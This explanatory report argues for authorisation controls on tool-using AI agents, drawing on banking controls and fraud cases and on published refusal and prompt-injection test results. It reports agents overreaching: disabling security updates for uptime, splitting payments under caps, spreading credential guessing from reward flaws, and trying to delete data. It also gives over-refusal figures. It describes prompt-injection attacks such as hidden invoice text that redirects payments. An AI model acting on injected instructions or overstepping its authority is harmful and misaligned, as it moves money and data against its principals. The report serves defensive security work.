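# Authorisation controls as a substitute for refusal in tool-using AI agents

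## What would it mean to control an agent's authority instead of relying on its refusals?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, acting over several steps towards a goal. Depending on the tools, it can read a mailbox, run commands on a computer, delete records or send money. Unlike a chatbot, it can act on a mistake before a person has a chance to step in. Developers can respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They can also limit what the agent can do, much as a bank limits what a clerk can do in case the clerk makes a mistake, is tricked or steals. Such a limit is an authorisation control, a rule enforced outside the model that determines whether an action is allowed, whatever the model outputs. Some security researchers propose using these controls for much of what refusal does today, and a few would replace refusal entirely.

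### From a model's request to its effect

A language model only produces text. To pay a bill, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "pay 400 pounds to account X", which other software must carry out. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of approval steps in agent software, divides this process into three stages. The model selects a call. The program around the model, the harness, schedules the call and resumes it after any pause. A workflow then carries out the decision, which in this example moves the money out of the account.

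A model refuses while it is selecting a tool call. Its training leads it to decline a request or an instruction it has read, so it never writes the harmful call. An authorisation control acts after the model has written a call. The control is applied by a policy gate, software that checks each call against written rules and allows it, denies it or asks for approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, uses the older term "reference monitor" and takes its conditions from operating system design. Every request must pass through the monitor, and nothing the agent can reach may alter the monitor or its rules. The paper proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats each running program.

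An instruction telling an agent to ask before deleting anything is not a control in this sense. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three language models a standing instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had them rule on 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The cases were prepared in advance, so the rate might differ in live use. But Jing's conclusion that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism" does not depend on the rate, because even if a model obeyed the instruction every time, nothing else would be enforcing it.

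The controls come largely from finance. A limit caps the size, number or total of actions in a period, for example 5,000 pounds a payment and 20,000 pounds a day. Under dual approval, which banks also call maker-checker, one party proposes an action and a different party must approve it. Segregation of duties divides a process so that no single party can complete and conceal a harmful transaction. For example, the person who pays suppliers cannot also edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts.

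### Deception, harmful users and overreach

A third party can deceive an agent into doing harm. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments at their users' expense.

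An agent's own user can be the attacker, as six government cyber security agencies from five countries illustrate in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their example, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover deleting the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is authorised to order it.

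Overreach is harmful action that exceeds what an agent was authorised to do and that nobody requested. The same guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Nobody has attacked this agent or wants the result. American officials make a similar distinction in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), which lists attacks through adversarial data separately from the risk that "uncompromised models" cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective.

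The distinction matters because a defence against one source can be useless against another. A filter that searches documents for hidden instructions will not catch an agent that overreaches, because there is no instruction to find. Asking the user to confirm a payment may protect someone whose agent has been tricked, but a dishonest user will confirm it anyway. A policy gate has the advantage that it does not need to identify the source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the gate should block a prohibited action whether manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective produced it. That argument covers only what the policy prohibits, and the paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people meant.

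### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a party tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

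The user had no right to touch the billing file, and by Hardy's account the compiler had no identifiable bug. The compiler held authority from both the company and whoever was running it, but had no way to mark which authority it was using for which task. Hardy proposed replacing names with what he called capabilities. The user would have to give the compiler a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without rights over the billing file would have no token to give.

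A language model is a harder case than the compiler. David C made this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where he is a technical director. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that flaw because a database can keep a query strictly separate from the data inserted into it. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next piece. Training can make a model favour its developer's words over a stranger's, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between them. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies.

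He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools the company would give the stranger. The rule is sound but severe, because many agents are useful precisely for reading strangers' text and acting on it with the company's authority.

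### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and makes a tool call to the bank. One invoice, for 4,800 pounds, appears to come from a regular supplier. It also contains a request, in white text on a white background, to send the payment to a new account that belongs to a thief.

In October 2026, the email security company Sublime reported a similar case, an invoice fraud campaign that used hidden text to target email agents. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) writes that the fake invoices were for about $88,000 and that the invisible text told any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message to an address at the target company's accounts department. Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never revealed the hidden text, some included it in a summary,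 and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent mentions no company that lost money.

In the example, refusal means that the model identifies the white text as an instruction from somebody with no right to give it. The model declines to pay the new account and, at best, alerts the finance staff. The company needs no other controls for this to work. But suppliers do change banks, so a model may mistake the text for ordinary billing information. If refusal is the only defence, the payment then goes to the new account.

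A limit of 5,000 pounds per payment would not stop this theft, because the payment is only 4,800 pounds, but it does cap the loss from each payment. With a daily limit of 20,000 pounds, the thief can take that much each day until somebody notices. A policy gate could also deny any payment to an account that is not on the company's list, which would block this payment as long as the list is correct.

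Keeping the list accurate requires segregating duties. If the agent can pay suppliers but cannot edit their bank details, a deceived agent can at most pass on a request to change them. The thief then has to persuade the employee who maintains the list, who should phone the supplier on a known number before changing anything.

Dual approval requires a person to approve the payment before it goes through. The gate holds the tool call and shows a member of the finance staff the supplier, the amount and the account. This stops the theft if she compares the account with the one on file. But if she just sees a familiar name and a plausible sum and clicks "approve", the theft succeeds and the records show that a human authorised it.

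The same controls can also fail when the harm comes from the user or the agent itself rather than from hidden text. A finance manager might tell the agent to pay a sham company owned by his brother, and dual approval would catch him only if somebody else is the approver. An agent told to clear every overdue bill by Friday might split a 9,000-pound invoice into two payments to get under the single-payment cap. No attacker is involved, yet only the daily limit still applies.

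### A strong and a weak version of the proposal

Companies that build agents have begun to describe them in terms of staff supervision. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to lie to the worker, and some to make threats, so it does not rely only on the worker's judgement. Separate systems cap how much any customer can receive and flag likely fraud. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human agent would have in a similar situation, and to implement them. It aims to limit the effect of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed".

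David C of the NCSC similarly recommends safeguards that contain no language model and constrain what the system can do, rather than safeguards that only try to keep malicious text away from the model. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would have several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions and a human also approve high-stakes ones. They also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. The threat of dismissal or prosecution, for instance, does not deter an agent as it does a clerk.

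These bodies claim only that controls limit the damage when refusal fails, and none proposes giving up refusal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar position. It accepts that a robust model reduces the demands on other defences and objects only to relying on the model alone. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) also supports using both. It assigns to alignment the cases where an agent recognises an objective as harmful and to authorisation the cases where it does not, and holds that neither can substitute for the other.

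In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) make the strong claim that controls should replace refusal for actions. They reason that abusive or dangerous text is harmful in itself, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold it. A command to delete a user's account is harmless as text, and whether it does harm depends on what the user permitted. Let A be the authority the user granted and auth(a) the authority that an action a exercises. The action stays within bounds only if auth(a) ⊆ A, that is, if it uses nothing outside the grant. In their view, the model is never given A, so training on text cannot teach it this relation, but a gate that holds A can check it directly. They also argue that, with the gate in place, developers could remove defensive training from the model and recover the abilities lost through it.

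This argument has merit, but its premise is too strong. A developer can write the grant into the agent's instructions for the model to read, although this does not force the model to comply. In one of Li and Zhao's own cases, a model with defensive training carried out a malicious request to delete an account, while the same model without that training refused. The case counts against one way of training models to resist attacks, but it also weakens Li and Zhao's argument, because the model's own judgement had stopped a harmful action with no gate present. They also list how to specify A for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, and a gate cannot check a grant that nobody has written down.

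OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the strong claim. The statement carries some weight because OpenAI sees attempts that outsiders do not. However, OpenAI cannot count attacks that nobody noticed, and the attempts it describes mostly aim to leak private information and involve no payment. The same post reproduces an injected email from 2025 that worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also does not expect training to eliminate the problem. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

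Researchers who test defences usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The weak claim holds if adding controls to a model that already refuses lowers the attack success rate without reducing benign utility too much. The strong claim holds only if an agent achieves a low attack success rate and high benign utility with a model that has not been trained to refuse. Neither figure measures overreach, which can happen without an attacker and in a task that counts as complete. Li and Zhao therefore want a separate score for whether each action stayed within the authority granted.

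## How do banks contain error and fraud by their own staff?

At most banks, no employee can send a large payment alone, and other people check the accounts afterwards. Decades of bank losses show where these practices work and where they fail.

### A large payment from entry to audit

Suppose a construction company asks its bank to pay 3 million pounds to a steel supplier. A clerk enters the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The payment system records her login and confirms that her role allows her to enter payments of this size and that the customer has the money. It then puts the payment in a queue without sending any money.

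A second employee, the checker, opens the payment under his own login and compares it with the company's original instruction. The system will not accept the clerk's login for this step. At some banks the checker must retype the amount and account number without seeing what the clerk typed, and the system rejects the payment if the two entries differ. This is slower than clicking "approve", but it forces the checker to read the instruction. The largest payments may need a third person's approval.

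A payments team then releases the payment to the network that settles transfers between banks. Until then, the bank can stop the payment by itself. Afterwards, it has to ask the receiving bank to return the money, and may end up in court.

Later that day or the next morning, staff in another department carry out reconciliation, comparing the bank's ledger with an outside record, such as the central bank's statement of the bank's account there. If the ledger shows 3 million pounds and the statement shows 30 million, they investigate. These employees cannot enter, approve or release payments, so none of them can make a false payment and then explain away the mismatch. Using an outside record also helps, because a thief who can alter the bank's ledger usually cannot alter the central bank's.

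As in the invoice example, staff who cannot enter payments maintain the payee details. Otherwise the clerk could change the steel supplier's account number on file, and the checker would compare the payment with a false record.

Many banks also make staff in sensitive posts take leave, often for two weeks in a row. The employee loses access to the bank's systems while away, and a colleague does the work. Some frauds need constant attention, such as moving money between accounts every few days to hide a shortfall. The colleague may notice the shortfall when the transfers stop. Finally, internal auditors test samples of payments and check whether managers apply the controls. They report to the board so that the managers they examine cannot suppress the findings.

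Permission checks, second approval and control of payee details can prevent a loss because they act before a payment is released. Reconciliation, compulsory leave and audit detect losses afterwards. A bank that finds a false payment within an hour may be able to recall it, whereas an audit a year later mostly stops the thief from taking more. The prospect of detection can also deter some employees from stealing.

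### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these practices into a set of rules for computer systems. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that military systems mostly protect secrets, while a business cares more about whether its records are correct. A business can check its records by counting its stock and money and comparing the totals with its files, as the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains.

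In the Clark-Wilson model, users never edit protected data directly. They can only run procedures that somebody has certified to always leave valid data valid. For example, a certified procedure for transferring x pounds between accounts with balances a and b changes (a, b) to (a − x, b + x), so the total stays the same. An employee who can only run this procedure cannot create money by typing a new balance into one account. Other procedures, such as reconciliation, check that the data is valid at a given moment.

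The system also keeps a list of permitted combinations of a user, a procedure and the data that user may run it on. If (clerk, enter payment, customer accounts) is on the list and (clerk, approve payment, customer accounts) is not, the clerk can enter payments but cannot approve them. The system must verify each user's identity before it checks the list, and every procedure must write to a log that users can add to but not erase.

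Whoever draws up the list must respect separation of duty, Clark and Wilson's term for segregation of duties. Their example is a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the goods' arrival, recording the invoice's arrival and authorising payment. One person who controlled all four could pay for goods that never arrived. For the same reason, a person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Employees can defeat the separation by colluding, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that a thief could not count on having an accomplice.

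The computer enforces four of the model's nine rules, and people must certify the other five. In any such system, software can reliably block every combination that is missing from the list, but people must judge whether the list gives one clerk too much power.

One certification rule covers data from outside, such as an invoice, which starts out unprotected. A procedure that takes in such data must either convert it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. A language model cannot meet that standard, because nobody can show what it will do with every possible invoice. It can, however, take the place of a user, so that the agent proposes a payment and a certified procedure checks the proposal and carries it out.

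Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, but it did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described dynamic separation rules, under which what a user may do depends on what has already happened. For example, Ann and Bob may both have the right to enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves their own. A fixed list of job permissions cannot enforce this, because the system has to know who entered each payment.

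### Five failures

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because it had not separated duties. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at its futures office in Singapore. Settlement staff confirm trades and arrange payment for them, so the people best placed to discover his losses worked for him. He hid the losses in an account numbered 88888, and they had reached 827 million pounds by the time he fled, according to the Board of Banking Supervision's report on the collapse. Barings' own auditors had recommended taking settlement away from him in 1994, but they had no power to enforce this, and management had not done it. Head office also kept sending him cash without checking his requests against the trades that supposedly required it.

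Société Générale, a French bank, had separate control staff, but they depended on Jérôme Kerviel, one of the traders they checked, for their information. Kerviel built up unauthorised positions of about 50 billion euros, and the bank lost 4.9 billion euros when it closed them in January 2008. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones, then cancelled or replaced them before anyone confirmed them with the other party. The bank's limit applied to his net risk, which the false trades kept small. Its internal inspectors reported in May 2008 that control staff had raised more than 70 alerts but had usually accepted Kerviel's explanations. Kerviel told investigators that he had taken only four days' holiday in 2007, which should itself have been a warning. The bank discovered the scheme when it contacted the supposed counterparty to some of his trades, which did not recognise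 them.

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank posed as staff and sent 35 payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to instruct one another. They instructed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. In a criminal complaint made public in 2018, the US Justice Department attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea. Because the thieves controlled the computers and logins that employees used to approve payments, requiring approval from several employees made little difference. Their malware also interfered with the printed confirmations that would have alerted the bank.

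The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million. It held the others partly by luck. Reuters reported that the address of a Manila bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", which matched the name of an unrelated company under sanctions. Another bank questioned a misspelt payee, which saved $20 million bound for Sri Lanka. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, and Bangladesh has recovered only part of it. The checks that worked were all at institutions whose computers the thieves did not control.

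In August 2020, Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, as if Revlon were repaying the loan. One contractor had entered the transaction, a second had checked it and a Citibank manager had given final approval. According to Judge Jesse Furman's ruling of February 2021, all three believed that changing one setting in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank, when they needed to change three. The software did warn that funds would leave the bank, but they assumed this meant the interest. Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank established its right to that money only on appeal in September 2022.

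A far larger error at Citigroup cost the bank nothing. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the bank had credited $81 trillion to a customer's account the previous April, when it meant to credit $280. An employee was using a backup screen on which the amount field already contained 15 zeros, and did not delete them. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit within hours. Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank.

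The two Citigroup cases suggest that what each reviewer examines matters more than how many reviewers there are. The three people who approved the Revlon payment looked at the same screen and shared the same misunderstanding, so the second and third reviews added almost no protection. The employee who caught the $81 trillion credit was looking at balances, where the error was obvious. Likewise, Société Générale asked Kerviel himself for years before it learned the truth from a counterparty.

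### Fraud losses with and without controls

Famous failures are poor evidence of how well controls work in ordinary companies. The largest regular survey on this comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators each described the largest case of fraud by an organisation's own staff that they had handled between January 2024 and September 2025. The 2,402 usable cases came from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

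ACFE compared organisations that had each of 18 controls with organisations that did not. The table gives seven of them.

| Control | Share of victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
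| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 months |

These figures are correlations, so they don't prove that the controls reduce losses. A code of conduct, for example, is unlikely to halve the amount stolen on its own. Organisations that have one probably also tend to have good accountants, working reconciliations and managers who read reports. The same could be true of organisations that use surprise audits or compulsory leave. Size also complicates the comparison, because only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with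 32% of larger ones.

The sample is also limited to frauds that happened and were discovered, which could make controls look weaker than they are. If dual approval stops a theft, investigators have no case to report. The survey offers no direct estimate for dual approval or segregation of duties, because neither is among the 18 controls.

ACFE's data offer some indirect evidence about separation of duties. The median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. This fits the idea that separation limits what someone can steal alone and that collusion gets around it, although bigger schemes may simply need more people. When ACFE asked investigators what weakness had contributed most to each fraud, 33% named a lack of controls and 19% named someone overriding an existing control. Owners and executives, who are best placed to override controls,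 caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees.

### What carries over to software

Much of the banks' system does not depend on the clerk being human. A policy gate and separate control of payee details can restrain an agent, as in the invoice example. Reconciliation carries over especially well because a central bank's statement is equally good evidence whether a person or a program made the payment, and staff can compare it with the ledger without asking the agent what it did. As the Bangladesh theft shows, the agent must also be unable to reach the approver's login or the computer that enforces the rules.

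Other parts of the system work because employees fear dismissal and prosecution. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to the police or prosecutors, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned that such threats do not deter an AI agent. A surprise audit would therefore still find an agent's errors, but it would not act as a deterrent.

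Banks also rely on colleagues to report fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Investigators recalled at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of perpetrators, most often that the person lived beyond their means. An AI agent would not show that sign. Replacing a payments team with agents also removes people who might have reported fraud, along with some who might have committed it.

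The slow pace of human work limits the damage a clerk can do, although nobody designed it as a control. A clerk who enters 50 payments a day can make at most 50 bad ones before the next morning's reconciliation. Software can make thousands in that time. In 2012, a faulty program lost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes. Daily reconciliation may therefore come too late for an agent unless another control limits what it can do between checks.

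Dual approval also assumes that two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same crime. The Revlon payment shows that people can make the same mistake, and research on double-checking has not settled how much a second reviewer adds. Still, two clerks have different memories, suspicions and loyalties, and a thief who tries to recruit a colleague risks exposure. Two copies of one language model have the same training, so hidden text in an invoice that deceives the first will often deceive the second. The second approval may therefore add little protection, even if the copies have separate logins.

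Compulsory leave is harder to apply to AI agents. It exposes schemes that one person has to keep going, and an agent that starts each task without memory has no such scheme to maintain. For an agent with lasting memory, the nearest equivalent would be to give its work to a person or a different system for a while and compare the results. This would also reveal unintentional errors that the agent repeats.

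### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

Regulators have begun to consider how these controls should apply to AI. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, opened a consultation on AI in financial institutions. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes 12 non-binding practices for institutions to choose from, including risk assessment, performance monitoring, cyber security and human oversight. The FSB gives particular attention to agents because of their autonomy. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warns of unauthorised or illegal actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems, and says these risks can "materialise at great speed".

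The Financial Stability Board also doubts that people can watch agents closely enough. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's recommendations, which include using AI systems to monitor agents. In its consultation, the board advises banks to give agents only the permissions they need.

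GOLDAi, which is developing authorisation software for banks, objected that this approach relies too heavily on governing how agents behave. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that having a second AI watch the first still leaves open what authorises a regulated action. The company proposed that the bank also make an explicit decision to allow each consequential action before an AI system takes it. The bank would record who requested the action, under what delegated authority, which policies and facts applied, and any conditions. An auditor could then use that record, rather than the model's own explanation, to reconstruct why the bank allowed a payment.

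The company has a commercial reason to raise this objection. Its founder, Malka Sprung, discloses in an accompanying paper that the company's prototype implements parts of the design and that she has applied for a patent. She does not claim any results comparing the design with the alternatives. But the objection follows ordinary banking practice. Before a clerk can send 3 million pounds, someone with the authority to do so must approve that particular payment, even if her past payments were fine and a colleague is watching her.

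The objection is less persuasive as a description of the whole consultation. Restricting an agent's permissions is an authorisation control, and GOLDAi itself cites a case study in which an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The main disagreement is over whether banks should have to apply such controls to all consequential actions or may choose to apply them to some.

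The FSB published its final report in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions added material on agents and that the practices remain voluntary. One case study describes tests at a large life insurer, in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The final list still has 12 practices, including human oversight, but it does not separately require an agent's actions to be authorised before they take effect.

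## How reliably do trained models refuse when they hold tools?

How much an agent needs authorisation controls depends partly on how often its model refuses without them. Developers test this before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety.

### How developers train refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and nothing at this stage teaches it to decline a request. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores many of the model's responses and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. To teach refusal, a developer rewards the model for declining to write malware, for example, and also for helping with legitimate security work. Without the second reward, a model could get a perfect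 score by refusing everything.

Prompt injection requires different training, because the model should ignore an instruction in a document and carry on with the user's task. OpenAI describes one way to teach this in *GPT-Red* (2026), which is to train an attacking model and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it makes a defender fail in a specified way, such as uploading private data. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, which the defenders then learn from.

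OpenAI used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. The strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user rather than a document tries to override the developer's instructions.

Refusal training adjusts the numbers inside a model that determine how likely each response is, making refusal more likely in situations that resemble the training examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers where refusal will fail, and testers cannot try every input. Most models also generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request nine times and carry it out the tenth.

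Refusal training also leaves harmful abilities largely intact. For some tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" variant of a model, which has had less of this training. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the helpful-only variant scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 when it ran a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting, a task the fully trained model refused. An attacker who gets past the refusal can therefore use that ability.

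Training rewards can also reinforce behaviour the developer did not intend. Some of Anthropic's practice tasks for computer use rewarded guessing login credentials, and the guessing spread to other computer-use tasks. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

New models do not always refuse more reliably than their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI's November 2026 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, attempts by users to talk a model out of refusing. OpenAI partly offset this by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

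### Attacks hidden in content

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents with hidden instructions. It built a benchmark from 1,804 entries that worked on several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and try to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or send money. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

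| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in graphical computer use, where an agent clicks and types on an ordinary screen. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% where the agent called tools directly. Anthropic reports a 15-attempt rate of 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% for its new model on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

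Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because people tailor their attacks to the model they target. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from attacks written for other models.

Many people use weaker models than these. In October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and GPT-6 Luna to the rest. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which are hidden in content, and Luna resisted 95.80%. Astra had resisted 99.79% in OpenAI's September test. If the tests are comparable, an injection was about 14 times as likely to work on Sol as on Astra, and 20 times as likely to work on Luna.

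Testing with a fixed set of attacks underestimates how well attackers do when they adapt to their target. Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker practises on the test scenarios beforehand and gets 200 attempts at each. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic took attacks that had worked against an older model and tried each scenario ten times. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

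| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Graphical computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

Most of the coding failures came from a model other than Fable 5.1. When a safety classifier (a program that sorts content by risk) detects possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself with no failures.

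That is good evidence for the new model, but it is weaker than it looks, because the classifier sent the attacks that most resembled hacking to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 did not receive a random sample. Customers are also exposed to whichever model answers, so the relevant figure is the one for the whole system, which is 12.80% with the extra safeguards on and 56.87% with them off. Claude Opus 5 did worse without the safeguards, at 90.93%, and some of those attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

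Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker usually does not know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. The results still show how much a rate depends on the test. Fable 5.1 was weaker in computer use than in coding on the fixed benchmark, but much weaker in coding against the automated attacker. A company deciding where it could safely use an agent might draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

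The extra safeguards for coding and computer use are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The probes and classifier together stopped every attack, whereas 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without them. The zero in the table therefore does not measure refusal, because the classifier acts after the model has written its call.

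### Malicious users and over-refusal

Models refuse less reliably when the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic tested its coding agent, Claude Code, on 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware or building software to monitor someone without consent. It also tested 61 requests that were legitimate or dual-use (useful for either attack or defence), such as scanning a network. It ran each request ten times, without the additional safeguards it may apply to customers. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. In a separate test, it refused 96 of 112 harmful computer-use tasks (85.7%), which included surveillance and large-scale abuse.

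These failure rates of about 10% and 14% are far above the 0.1% for a single injection on Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests are too different to compare directly, but one plausible reason for a gap is that a model can ignore an injected instruction without deciding whether it is harmful. An instruction in a supplier's invoice, for example, comes from somebody with no right to give orders. When the instruction comes from the user, the model has to judge the user's purpose. A security consultant and a thief may type the same request, and either can claim to have permission. Anthropic found that its new model accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, though it could not verify them. A bank's payment system would look up the clerk's permissions instead.

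The main drawback of refusal training is over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests. In the Claude Code test, the new model did not help with 1.6% of the legitimate and dual-use requests. Opus 5 failed to help with only 0.3%, but it also refused fewer of the malicious requests (83.6%). Better training can ease this trade-off. The new model's predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, did slightly better than the new model on both counts, refusing 90.7% of the malicious requests and failing to help with 1.0% of the others.

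Over-refusal was rarer in conversation. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through its developer interface, the model refused none of the harmless questions about child safety, suicide or self-harm. In Anthropic's app, where the model has extra safety instructions, it refused 0.17% of the child safety questions and 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm.

A model can resist prompt injections without refusing more legitimate requests, because it can ignore a hidden instruction and still finish its task. OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red did not affect the model's normal abilities, and that the model's resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. The rewards encouraged this because the defending models had to complete their tasks as well as resist injections.

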